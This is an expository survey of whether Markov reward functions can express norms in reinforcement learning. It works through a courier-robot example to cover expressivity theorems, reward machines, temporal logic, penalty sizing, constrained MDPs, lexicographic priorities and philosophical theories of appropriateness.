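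A reward that works in one building may fail in another, even with the same states and actions. For some tasks, each of several worlds has a reward that expresses the task, but no single reward expresses it in all of them. So Alice may need to know exactly where Bob will work. If she has a finite list of possible places, she can extend the test to cover them all.

### Five conditions on a goal

The 2021 theorem proves that inexpressible tasks exist without saying exactly which tasks they are. Bowling and colleagues found the boundary, using a different definition of a goal. They treat a goal as a preference between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preference meets five conditions:

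1. **Completeness.** For any two prospects, the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** The preferences never go round in a circle.
3. **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The same holds for a biased coin.
4. **Continuity.** If an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
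5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two futures can't reverse the preference between them.

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice. They guarantee that a utility function u can score whole histories. This is enough to define a kind of reward, since Alice can set the reward for each step to the change in u. However, she may need to remember the entire history to calculate that change.

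The fifth condition removes the need for memory. If t is the first step and A and B are two futures, it amounts to

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. A shared first step can shrink the difference between two futures or leave it alone, but it cannot make the worse one better.

Ordinary norms give reason to doubt most of these conditions. In their 2024 essay, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to question completeness. Values such as happiness and justice may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A reward function cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

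A preference for fair lotteries conflicts with the independence axiom. If giving a wheelchair to either of two patients is equally good, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first patient. Most people would prefer the coin toss. One could save the axiom by including how the patient was chosen in the description of the outcome, so that getting the wheelchair by lot and getting it by favouritism count as different outcomes.

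Independence also rules out some kinds of caution about risk, and people's choices often violate it. Bowling and colleagues answer that goals are distinct from what people do to pursue them, so evidence of irrational behaviour doesn't show that the goals themselves break the axioms.

Strict priorities violate continuity, which requires that some small risk to the drowning child be worth taking to keep the dinner promise. If saving the child comes strictly before keeping the promise, no such risk is worth taking, however small.

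Norms violate the fifth condition more often than the others, since any duty that arises from past events can violate it. For instance, whether the courier should ring the owner's bell depends on whether it crossed the garden, so the first part of the trip reverses the preference about the rest.

Bowling and colleagues explain the corridor type of counterexample in the same way. Keeping left is better in the second corridor only if the robot kept left in the first, so the goal breaks the fifth condition. They note that follow-up work in 2022 resolved the counterexample by constructing a richer state. Their diagnosis is correct. It shows that the state must be defined so that the fifth condition holds, not that there is anything wrong with wanting a robot to stay on one side.

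The 2021 paper has a second type of counterexample, in which Alice cares what the robot would do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues respond that goals concern outcomes, and here the outcomes are the same. Their response seems right for most robots, though people sometimes blame a person who would have stolen money if a drawer had been open.

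They also object more generally to stating goals as policies, because part of intelligence is working out how to achieve a goal, and an agent given a policy only has to carry it out.

### Several aims, risk and what remains possible

In their main theorems, Skalse and Abate count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They argue that training in a complex world rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. This is a good reason to care about the order, but it makes inexpressibility easier to prove, because a reward can fail their test and still have a good optimal policy.

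Their first theorem is about agents with several aims, each with its own reward. If any Markov reward over the same states reproduces the overall ordering of policies, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does so too. Any ordering that no weighted sum can produce is therefore inexpressible. (The theorem is a relative of one that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.)

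Suppose a robot has ten food parcels to divide between two villages, and the aim is for the worse-off village to get as many as possible. The right split is five each. If the reward is a weighted sum of the parcels each village gets, with weights w₁ and w₂, then giving x parcels to the first village returns w₁x + w₂(10 − x), which is a straight line in x. If the weights differ, the best policy gives all ten parcels to the village with the larger weight. If they are equal, every split returns the same reward, including ten and zero.

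Adding memory to the state only partly solves this problem. If the state records what each village has received, Alice can give the robot a reward at the end based on the smaller total, which makes the even split optimal. But the theorem concerns a different norm, which is to maximise the smaller of the two *expected* totals. A robot that tosses a coin and gives all ten parcels to the winning village does as well as possible by that norm, because each village receives five on average. It earns nothing under Alice's reward, because one village always receives no parcels. Many people would prefer the norm that Alice's reward expresses.

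Skalse and Abate's second theorem is about risk. A robot might prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent such caution with a curve that flattens out, so that each extra point is worth less than the one before. When γ is at least 0.5, Alice can't turn a reward into a cautious one by finding a second reward whose return follows that curve, because if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the return of one is a rescaled version of the other, perhaps with a constant added.

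The reason is again that a Markov reward cannot use the past unless the state records it, and whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how many points the robot already has. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the theorem includes trajectories that may be impossible in a given world. In a world that branches like a tree, only one route leads to each state, so Alice can build any curve she likes into her reward. But she would need to know the tree in detail, and her reward might not work in other worlds.

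The third theorem covers modal tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. The paper's example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Some safety norms are also modal, such as the requirement that a robot keep a fire exit usable even if nobody uses it that day.

In a building she knows, Alice can list the places where the robot would block the exit and put a penalty on each. So for any one world, there is a Markov reward that expresses the task. But unless the modal part of the task makes no difference, no single reward works in every world, since the same spot may block the exit in one building and be harmless in another. Remembering the past does not help, because the robot needs information about the building.

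Skalse and Abate think that writing a separate list for each building defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to produce agents that can cope with environments they don't know. They sketch an alternative in which the agent learns its main task and also learns to estimate how well it could do a second task, such as returning to the start. The agent's reward then depends on this estimate. They did not implement the idea.

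### Telling the owner

Adding memory to the state is the usual repair for norms that depend on the past, and it works for the courier. Suppose again that entering the garden costs 5 points, so the shortcut returns 3 and the road 4. A courier that has crossed the garden must tell the owner before it completes the delivery. It can do this by sending a message, which takes no extra step. Alice could pay a bonus of 3 for telling or impose a charge of 3 for not telling:

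| What the courier does | Return with the bonus | Return with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the road | 4 | 4 |
| Crosses the garden and tells the owner | 6 | 3 |
| Crosses the garden and says nothing | 3 | 0 |

In both columns, telling is worth 3 points more than silence once the courier has crossed. But the bonus makes trespassing optimal, just as a large reward for leaving notes would encourage scraping cars. The charge puts the three policies in the order the norm implies. A bonus of less than 1 would also have been safe here, but Alice would need to know how the two routes compare in order to choose it.

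The penalty works only if the state records whether the courier crossed the grass. Without that record, Alice would have to penalise every courier that arrives without sending a message. A courier that took the road would then get 4 − 3 = 1 for saying nothing and 4 for sending the owner a pointless report, so it would send the report. Adding a yes-or-no entry, "report due", to the state lets Alice penalise only couriers that had something to report and didn't.

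### Reward machines

A reward machine is a systematic way to add this kind of memory. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them as events occur, and these moves determine the rewards. The courier needs a machine with two states, on top of the usual +10 for delivery and −1 per step:

| State of the machine | Event | Extra reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to report | Courier enters the garden | −5 | Report due |
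| Nothing to report | Courier messages the owner | −1 | Nothing to report |
| Report due | Courier messages the owner | 0 | Nothing to report |
| Report due | Courier delivers without a message | −3 | Run ends |

The second row discourages pointless messages. The agent has to see the machine's state as well as its surroundings. Otherwise, it would sometimes lose a point for sending the same message in the same place and sometimes not, with no way to tell why. Combining the two states makes the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms apply.

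*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) describes the main limit of reward machines. Because they have a finite number of states, they can recognise only regular languages, the patterns that a device with a fixed amount of memory can detect. A reward machine can check that a courier delivers within 8 steps, because it only has to count to 8. No reward machine can express "Return as many crates as you borrowed" if the number of crates is unlimited, but 21 states are enough if the courier can never borrow more than 20.

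Donnelly and colleagues avoid the limit by replacing the machine with a monitor that can store values in variables. In one of their examples, an agent that moves north by any distance must next move south by the same distance. The drawback is that the monitor may have infinitely many possible states, and each one it reaches is potentially another situation in which the agent has to learn what to do.

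After each event, the monitor also returns one of four verdicts: true, currently true, currently false or false. The "currently" verdicts mean that later events could still change the answer, which makes them useful for norms with deadlines. If a library book is due on Friday and the borrower still has it on Tuesday, the verdict is "currently false". It becomes "false" only if the borrower still has the book after Friday. A designer can therefore penalise "false" without penalising "currently false". Donnelly and colleagues found that agents learned tasks with a history more effectively when they could see the monitor's state than under an earlier system that hid it.

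### Temporal logic and the choice of a formalism

Linear temporal logic expresses norms about what happens over time more directly. It extends ordinary logic with the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The courier's prohibition becomes "always not in the garden", and its duty to report becomes "always, if in the garden, then eventually the owner knows". A formula is true or false of a complete run, and the agent maximises the probability that its run makes the formula true.

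Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another duty has been broken, are a problem for this approach. Using "and" to join the duty to report to the ban on entering the garden adds nothing to the ban, since a run that never enters the garden automatically satisfies the duty to report, and a run that enters makes the combined formula false whatever happens next. A courier that has already trespassed therefore gains nothing by telling the owner.

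*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves that in a deterministic environment, no formula in linear temporal logic can strictly rank three deterministic policies, because each policy produces a single run and the formula gives that run either 0 or 1. The courier's norm needs three ranks: taking the road, trespassing and telling, and trespassing and staying silent. A numerical reward can express this ranking, as the penalty of 3 showed.

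In other cases the logic can score behaviour in a way that discounted rewards can't. Suppose a robot runs forever and has a 0.1% chance of entering the garden on each step. It is certain to enter eventually, so "always not in the garden" gives it a score of 0, while a robot that never enters scores 1. With a penalty of 5 per entry and γ = 0.9, the first robot's expected loss is 5 × 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.05. As the chance of entering shrinks, this loss falls smoothly to zero, but the logical score stays at 0 until the chance is exactly zero, then jumps to 1. Subramani and colleagues show that Markov rewards and reward machines always change smoothly in this way, so neither can reproduce the jump. The jump suits an absolute prohibition but not a norm that treats fewer violations as better, because a robot that enters once a century scores the same as one that enters daily.

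Linear temporal logic also describes only what happens in a run, so it cannot express the norm about keeping the fire exit usable. Skalse and Abate note that computation tree logic, which can refer to the different ways a run might continue, can express many such norms.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective. One counts as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can, in every finite world. They settled this for all 289 ordered pairs and found that the practical methods differ in what they cannot express. Maximising the average reward per step over an endless run, for example, gives no weight to anything that happens only in the opening stretch, so a single trespass on the first day would not count. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term for how the agent spreads its probability across actions, so it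 could make the fair coin toss for the wheelchair uniquely optimal, which a plain reward cannot. Each of these two methods, along with reward machines, linear temporal logic and a method that applies a curve to the expected return, can express some ordering that none of the other four can.

The comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state of the world, so it excludes the usual setup for reward machines, in which the agent can also see the machine's state. Some of the more expressive methods also need implausible resources. One version of multi-objective learning may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 40,000 functions for a courier with 100 squares and four moves. Subramani and colleagues did not study how hard each method is to use, but they suspect that none of the most expressive ones is tractable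 in general.

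## Theorems on penalties, limits and priorities

A Markov reward can express a ban on entering the garden, but Alice still has to choose the size of the penalty, and the right size depends on facts unrelated to the ban, such as the length of the road.

### How large a penalty must be

In the original example, the courier's 6-step road returns 4 and the 2-step shortcut returns 8 − p, so the road is better only if the penalty p is above 4. If roadworks lengthen the road to 12 steps, it returns 10 − 12 = −2, and p has to be above 10. A courier that learns with a penalty of 5 will therefore keep to the road before the roadworks and cross the lawn after them, even though the norm and the penalty are the same.

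The penalty must be even larger if the courier steps on the grass only some of the time. Suppose the road again takes 6 steps, but a 2-step path runs along the edge of the garden, and a courier that takes it strays onto the grass one time in ten. The path's expected return is 8 − 0.1p, which is lower than the road's return of 4 only if p is above 40.

In each case, p must be larger than

(task return gained by breaking the norm) ÷ (expected number of breaches)

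which is 4/1 for the original road, 10/1 during the roadworks and 4/0.1 for the edge path. Discounting has a similar effect to chance, because it shrinks penalties that arrive late. Suppose the courier gains 4 points now by leaving a gate open, and a dog gets into the garden 50 steps later. At γ = 0.9 the penalty counts for about 0.5% of its face value, so it must be above 776.

In any single finite MDP, some finite penalty is large enough, provided that returns are finite and at least one policy never breaks the norm. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and each one that breaks the norm has an expected number of breaches above zero. The ratio above is therefore finite for each of these policies, and Alice can set p higher than the largest ratio. Randomising between policies doesn't help the courier, because it only averages their returns and their breaches.

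No single penalty p is large enough for every world, because the shortcut has a higher return than the road whenever the road is longer than p + 2 steps. Alice could let the courier decline a job for a return of 0, and then any penalty above 8 would stop it from crossing the garden on purpose. But it would still take an edge path rather than decline if the chance of straying were small enough. If p is a million, it will accept any chance below 8 in a million.

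It isn't obvious that Alice should mind. Anyone who walks past a lawn runs a tiny risk of stumbling onto it, and few people think a ban on trespassing requires them to stay at home. The argument counts against penalties only for absolute norms. For other norms, the difficulty is that Alice has to work out how to weigh violations against other rewards, and do so again when the neighbourhood changes.

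### The ethical embedding theorem

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of calculation into an algorithm in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They define a moral value as a set of norms together with a score, from −1 to 1, for how praiseworthy each action is. The agent loses 1 for each breach of a norm and gains the score of each praiseworthy action. Actions that are blameworthy but permitted get 0, so that the reward does not restrict the agent more than the norms do. These numbers form an ethical reward, separate from the task reward.

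A policy is ethical, by their definition, if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as any policy can. It is ethical-optimal if it also does the task as well as any ethical policy. The theorem covers every finite MDP that has at least one ethical policy. In each of them there is a weight w such that every optimal policy for the combined reward

task reward + w × ethical reward

is ethical-optimal. The algorithm finds w in three steps, which are easy to follow with the courier's three routes:

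1. Compute the convex hull, meaning the policies that are optimal for at least one positive weight. The edge path has a task return of 8 and an ethical return of −0.1, and the road has 4 and 0. The shortcut through the garden has 8 and −1, so it drops out, because the edge path earns as much with a tenth of the trespassing.
2. Take the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical returns, here the road and the edge path.
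3. Find the weight at which they tie. Solving 4 = 8 − 0.1w gives w = 40, and any larger weight makes the road the only optimal route.

The ethically best policy needs to be compared only with the runner-up, because it beats any policy on the hull with a lower ethical return than the runner-up at a smaller weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the smallest weight that works, to keep the agent's environment close to the original. In their test, a game about litter, any weight above 7 works. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) presents the same construction, also with the minimum weight.

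The theorem is of limited practical help because computing the hull means solving the task for every possible weight. The algorithm has therefore already found the ethical policy by the time it computes the reward meant to teach that policy. If the environment is too large for this calculation, the designer knows that a suitable weight exists but not its value.

The theorem also depends on the assumption that an ethical policy exists, which philosophers call "ought implies can". If every route to the door carries some risk of straying, no policy is ethical and the theorem does not apply. It also doesn't apply if the most praiseworthy act requires a breach, such as crossing the garden to help someone who has fallen. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately set such dilemmas aside. In these cases their reward could behave strangely, because it adds praise and penalties for breaches together,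 and two good deeds worth 1 each would more than outweigh one trespass.

They included praise to represent actions that are good but not required, such as charity. But an ethical policy must earn as much praise as possible, so the courier must perform every available act of charity, no matter how late this makes the parcel. They concede that the definition seems too restrictive but argue that the guarantee requires it.

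People usually hold several values and rank them. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case, using linear programming and multi-objective learning. In its example, an autonomous vehicle has the values of safety, achievement (the vehicle's own objective) and comfort, and learns different behaviour depending on how they are ranked. The paper also reports how the amount of computation required changes as the number of values increases.

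When a reward function includes several values, their weights depend on one another. Suppose the garden penalty is 41 and an injured pedestrian is lying on the lawn. Helping requires entering the garden once and taking 4 extra steps, for a total loss of 45, so the penalty for walking past must be above 45. If Alice raises the garden penalty to 100, the penalty for walking past must rise above 104.

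An article on AIhub describes ordered normative restraining bolts, which also treat each norm as a separate objective. An earlier version penalized breaches and relied on trial and error to set the penalties. It needed retraining whenever the norms changed, and it could not guarantee that the optimal policy would break as few norms as possible.

### Limits instead of penalties

Alice could also state how much trespassing she will tolerate and let the algorithm set the penalty. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected totals of one or more other quantities within limits. Developers of language models use a version of this when they train a separate cost model.

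Suppose the owner tolerates an average of 0.25 garden entries per trip, and there is no edge path. If the courier takes the shortcut through the garden with probability q, its expected return is 8q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 4q, and its expected number of entries is q. The courier does best within the limit by crossing on a quarter of its trips, chosen at random, for an expected return of 5. Always taking the road returns only 4, and always crossing breaks the limit.

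The standard way to solve such problems is to build a Lagrangian, which moves the limit into the objective at a price λ per unit:

4 + 4q − λ(q − 0.25)

The multiplier λ plays the same role as the penalty p. Always crossing is optimal when λ is below 4, and never crossing is optimal when it is above 4. No value of either makes the mix Alice wants uniquely optimal, because at exactly 4 the expression equals 5 for every q, and that mix ties with all the other policies, including always crossing.

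Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses this point against Sutton's hypothesis. An MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some constrained MDPs every deterministic policy is worse than the best randomized one, so even the ideal λ cannot turn the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP. He calls the belief that it can "the scalarization fallacy", and concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" except in problems without such constraints. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, extend the negative result to a wider class of goals, which includes constrained MDPs and some forms of learning from demonstrations. No reward that stays fixed over time can express every goal in this class.

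Szepesvári's result assumes that the single-reward problem has the same states and actions as the constrained one. Alice can remove the obstacle by adding memory to the state, as in the hospital corridors example. With a trip counter, she can set the penalty to 0 on every fourth trip and to 5 on the others. The courier will then cross on exactly one trip in four, with an average return of 5.

Algorithms can also find the random mix during training by raising the penalty weight λ while the agent is over the limit and lowering it while the agent is under. Szepesvári argues that λ has to change faster than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this approach converged, though slowly and with oscillations. When the policy changed faster than λ, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes. He found that nearly all the papers that update the two at different speeds change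 the policy faster. He had not seen a complete proof that his own version works, so his advice is plausible but not established.

Szepesvári remarks that it is hard to persuade people to accept random decisions because they raise questions of accountability. An owner who finds the courier robot on her lawn may not accept a probability of 0.25 as the explanation. The search can be restricted to deterministic policies, but checking whether any of them meets all the limits is NP-hard.

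A limit on an average also works like a budget. If half of the courier's trips go nowhere near a garden, a limit of 0.25 entries per trip lets it cross a garden on half of its other trips. Whether it may cross a particular lawn today therefore depends on its trips elsewhere. Pollution quotas work this way, but few norms against trespassing do.

Constrained MDPs express more than penalties only when the norm tolerates some breaches. With a limit of zero, the courier must take the road, and any penalty above 4 produces the same policy. For an absolute ban, the limit is only more convenient, because it stays correct when roadworks lengthen the road, whereas a penalty of 5 can become too small. But if every route carries some risk of straying, no policy satisfies a limit of zero, while with a penalty the courier would still take the least bad route.

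### Strict priority

Saving a drowning child comes before keeping any number of dinner promises. Lexicographic priority represents this by comparing policies on the most important objective first and using the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only if the first letters match.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the best policies by elimination. The procedure starts with all policies and keeps those whose expected return on the first objective is within a tolerance ε₁ of the best. It then keeps the remaining policies whose return on the second objective is within ε₂ of the best among them, and so on down the list. If the courier's first objective is to avoid the garden and the tolerance is zero, only the road remains after the first step. With a tolerance of 0.1 entries, the edge path remains too, and it has the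 highest return on the second objective, 8. Alice still has to choose a number, but it is now in units of garden entries, and she doesn't need to know the length of the road.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that constrained MDPs cannot express this kind of ordering. Alice could imitate it by setting each limit at the best achievable level, but she would need to know those levels in advance.

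In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a lexicographic ordering may have no real-valued representation, meaning no way to give every option a number so that better options always have higher numbers. The courier's world shows why. For each probability q below 1 of crossing the garden, consider two policies, one that walks briskly on its road trips and one that adds a pointless extra step. They have the same expected number of entries, so the brisk policy is better and must have a higher score, which leaves a gap between the two scores.

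Gaps for different values of q cannot overlap, because any policy with a lower q outranks any policy with a higher one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each value of q would have a fraction of its own. But this is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. Therefore no score can produce this ordering, however much memory Alice adds to the state.

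The proof requires a continuous range of policies. If Alice compares only finitely many policies, she can number them from worst to best. She can also use a weighted sum, as long as the weight on the first objective is larger than the biggest possible gain on the second divided by the smallest possible loss on the first. The same calculation gave 40 for the edge path. It also explains how the ethical embedding theorem can put ethics strictly first with a finite weight, since the theorem only has to get the best policy right.

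A reward that makes the right policy optimal can still misrank the others. With a penalty of 41, a courier that crosses the garden on 1% of its trips and otherwise takes the road has an expected return of 4.04 − 0.41 = 3.63. A courier that never enters the garden but wastes 10 steps on every trip has a return of −6. The reward therefore ranks the first courier higher, although lexicographic priority ranks the second higher. Skalse and Abate, who want a reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, prove that no Markov reward reproduces the whole lexicographic ordering, except in degenerate cases.

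Learning with strict priorities is difficult too. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the reward for the next step and the values of the states that follow. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that this equation does not apply to tasks with strict (lexicographic) priorities. The few earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees, and some had practical problems such as failing to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu offer fixes and a new algorithm, which they say could solve these problems.

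The drawbacks of strict priorities may also outweigh their benefits. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a forum post, reports that an agent solved a toy problem about breakable bottles faster with a cautious but flexible trade-off than with a strict threshold. One toy problem is weak evidence, but the result is plausible, since a courier that gave strict priority to staying off the grass would walk any distance to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of touching it.

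### A constraint written in logic

Alice can also leave the norm out of the rewards and write it as a formula. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alena Makarova and Houssam Abbas use a logic that can express requirements such as "with probability at least 0.8, reach the door without entering the garden". The reward describes only the mission, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy the formula.

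Their algorithm modifies policy improvement, a standard method that repeatedly looks for a better action in each state:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. In each state, calculate the probability of satisfying the formula after each available action.
3. Discard the actions for which this probability is below the required level.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected return, if it improves on the current one.
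5. Stop when no single switch helps.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the result is a local optimum, meaning that no change in a single state would improve it, although a combination of changes might. They tested the algorithm in worlds with four and six states, small enough that they could find the best policy by checking every one. The algorithm found the best policy in the smaller world, but in the larger one it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, when the best was worth 78.71. Allowing some random switches helped, but on a harder formula, even with the best setting, the algorithm found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs.

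The proof also seems to have a gap. Every switch is supposed to preserve compliance, but the algorithm checks the probability of compliance only from the state where it makes the switch. Suppose the courier has a 90% chance of reaching a junction without straying, and its current route from there never strays. A faster route from the junction has an 80% chance of being completed without straying. That meets the required level of 0.8, so the algorithm can accept it, but the chance of completing the whole trip without straying then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is below the required level.

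The method considers only deterministic policies. If the formula required the courier to avoid the garden with probability at least 0.75, the best policy would be the random mix with a return of 5, but the algorithm could select only the road.

The deontic logic that Makarova and Abbas use still depends on rewards. In it, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts optimally, which means maximising a second reward that nobody writes down. They describe the task as maximising the mission's reward among the policies that maximise this hidden reward, a two-level lexicographic priority. They suspect that the hidden reward could not be Markov for some formulas, but they have not proved it.

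### "Reward is enough" and its critics

In 2021, David Silver and colleagues argued that reward is enough for intelligence. One of their examples was a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. To do this well, it would need perception, memory, language and even the social skill to persuade children to make less mess. They held that a single number could represent a wide range of goals, including attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of several aims.

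Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. He accepts that designers could add constraints to the reward, but says that a person has to supply them and recheck them whenever the household changes, for example when the family gets a parakeet. He also thinks it absurd to let a robot learn by trial and error that it must not kill. These are good objections to the idea that norms will emerge from a simple goal, but they concern misspecification, since a better reward for cleanliness could take the children into account.

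In 2022, Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected on different grounds in a reply called "Scalar reward is not enough". They accepted the idea of maximising reward but disputed the assumption that it can be a single number. They argued that animals and people pursue several aims without reducing them to one, and that a general AI with a scalar reward would pose an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They favoured vector rewards, with one entry for each objective.

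The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues asked what would produce intelligent abilities, and a courier could become very intelligent while still trampling lawns. Vamplew and colleagues also asked whether people could control such an agent. The theorems on several aims and on risk support Vamplew and colleagues on the narrower question of what a scalar can represent without a richer state.

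*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains that a vector of returns does not by itself rank all policies. The shortcut is better for the parcel and the road is better for the garden, so neither is better for both. Someone has to supply a utility function that turns each vector into one number. Constraints and vectors are also numerical, and the methods differ in how they combine the numbers. An ordinary reward adds the penalty at every step, whereas a limit or a priority applies to the expected totals.

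The rule can change what the courier does. Here are its choices when the edge path is available, before and during the roadworks:

| How Alice combines deliveries and garden entries | Road takes 6 steps | Road takes 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 per entry | Edge path | Edge path |
| Penalty of 41 per entry | Road | Edge path |
| At most 0.25 expected entries | Edge path | Edge path |
| No expected entries | Road | Road |
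| Fewest entries first, then highest return | Road | Road |

The penalty of 41 is the only rule whose result depends on the roadworks. Keeping the quantities separate also helps when the norm changes. If the owner lifts the ban for a week, a courier that has learned separate estimates of delivery return and garden entries for each route can take the shortcut at once, while one that has learned only the combined totals would have to relearn them.

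## Philosophical arguments about numbers and appropriateness

The theorems assume that a norm is met as long as the best policy obeys it. Many philosophers require more, such as acting for a good reason or being able to justify the action afterwards. Knoks and Slavkovik use these requirements to work out which parts of a reinforcement-learning system we can sensibly call right, good or appropriate. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, legal, prudential and other standards have in common.

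### Four kinds of normative category

Most normative words belong to one of four classes:

| Class | Examples | What the words describe | Degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | Right, wrong, required, forbidden | Actions | No |
| Evaluative | Good, bad, better than | Actions and states of affairs | Yes |
| Fittingness | Appropriate, justified, warranted | An agent's response to a situation | No |
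| Reason-based | A reason for, a reason against | Facts that favour or oppose an action | Yes |

Fittingness is the least familiar of the four. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, someone donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The donation may be right, but it is not a fitting response, because eye colour is not a reason to donate.

They then apply the four classes to a learning agent. An action can be right, in the sense that it belongs to the optimal policy, even if its own reward is negative. The courier, for example, loses a point with every step, yet it ought to walk. Policies can also be right, good or fitting. A reward cannot be right or appropriate, because rewards come in degrees and rightness and appropriateness do not. A reward can therefore be read only as an amount of goodness or as a reason.

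Knoks and Slavkovik find both readings strained. Going for a run is good for your health and unpleasant while it lasts, so there are reasons for and against it, but the reward function returns only one number. Reasons also differ in kind, as a promise and a harm do, whereas any two numbers can be added.

They therefore prefer systems with a separate moral reward, and ideally several. Cake or Death does fairly well because it has a "true" ethical reward, although the content of that reward is odd. An agent that learned to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts does worse, because its designers mixed points for the game with penalties for misconduct. The method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues comes closest to what they want, with one reward for each value. But it ranks the values in a fixed order, and most philosophers think that the order depends on the case. Saving a drowning child matters more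 than keeping a promise to meet for dinner, but tending a child's grazed knee may not matter more than keeping a promise to drive someone to hospital.

### Behaviour or explanation

The argument about degrees limits only what we may call the reward. It doesn't rule out any behaviour, since the reward can still be highest for exactly the action that duty requires.

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the steps of a run, which makes the objection that reasons don't add up look more threatening. But a designer doesn't have to calculate the reward for a single step by adding one number per reason. In a stock example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. A weighted sum with −2 for each gives −4 for both together. A Markov reward can give +1 for jogging in hot rain, because the designer may choose any number for any state.

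So interacting reasons are a problem for weighted sums, not for rewards in general. But they make the reward harder to write. Twenty yes-or-no considerations have 1,048,576 combinations, too many to assign rewards to by hand. A neural network could learn the interactions from examples, but it would then be hard to recover the reasons from it.

A single number omits the reasons behind it, which can matter for later behaviour because designers need those reasons to work out how the number should change when circumstances do. Suppose Alice sets the penalty for entering the garden at 10, with 5 for the owner's objection and 5 for the crushed flowers. Another designer also chooses 10, but only because the owner objects. Both couriers take the road. If the owner then gives permission, Alice's penalty should fall to 5, which still keeps her courier on the road, while the other designer's should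 fall to 0, which makes the garden the better route.

Knoks and Slavkovik mention a similar pair of weaknesses in agents trained on human feedback. The agents' moral behaviour does not carry over to new environments, and they can justify their actions only by saying that they maximised the reward. Keeping the reasons separate would help with both problems, but the justification would still be incomplete, since someone could ask why the owner's objection counts at all. A Kantian and a utilitarian would answer differently, and both answers are compatible with the same 5 points.

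### Norms as patterns of approval

In everyday use, "appropriate" has less to do with an agent's reasons than with what other people will accept. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, start from this social sense. They build up their account of a norm in three steps:

1. A sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval, from a smile to a fine.
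2. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent.
3. A norm exists when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared among strangers in a community, encourages some behaviour or discourages its opposite.

Some norms are explicit, such as laws and proverbs, while others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on clear cases of standing too close but have no agreed wording for the rule. Norms among friends and families are different because they depend on the group's own history. For example, if you paid for dinner last time, it may be my turn.

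On this theory, appropriateness depends on context, is often arbitrary and changes over time. It also varies with role, so a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service agent. Leibo and colleagues are therefore suspicious of attempts to give AI systems one shared human objective. They argue that societies hold together through ways of settling conflicts between people with different objectives, and that trying to align everyone may end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

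A fixed reward function can track changing norms, just as a contract can refer to "the current interest rate". But the state would have to include the community, the courier's role, its history with the person at the door, and what people there currently approve of. When norms are implicit, there is no text that states what people approve of, so this information has to come from examples.

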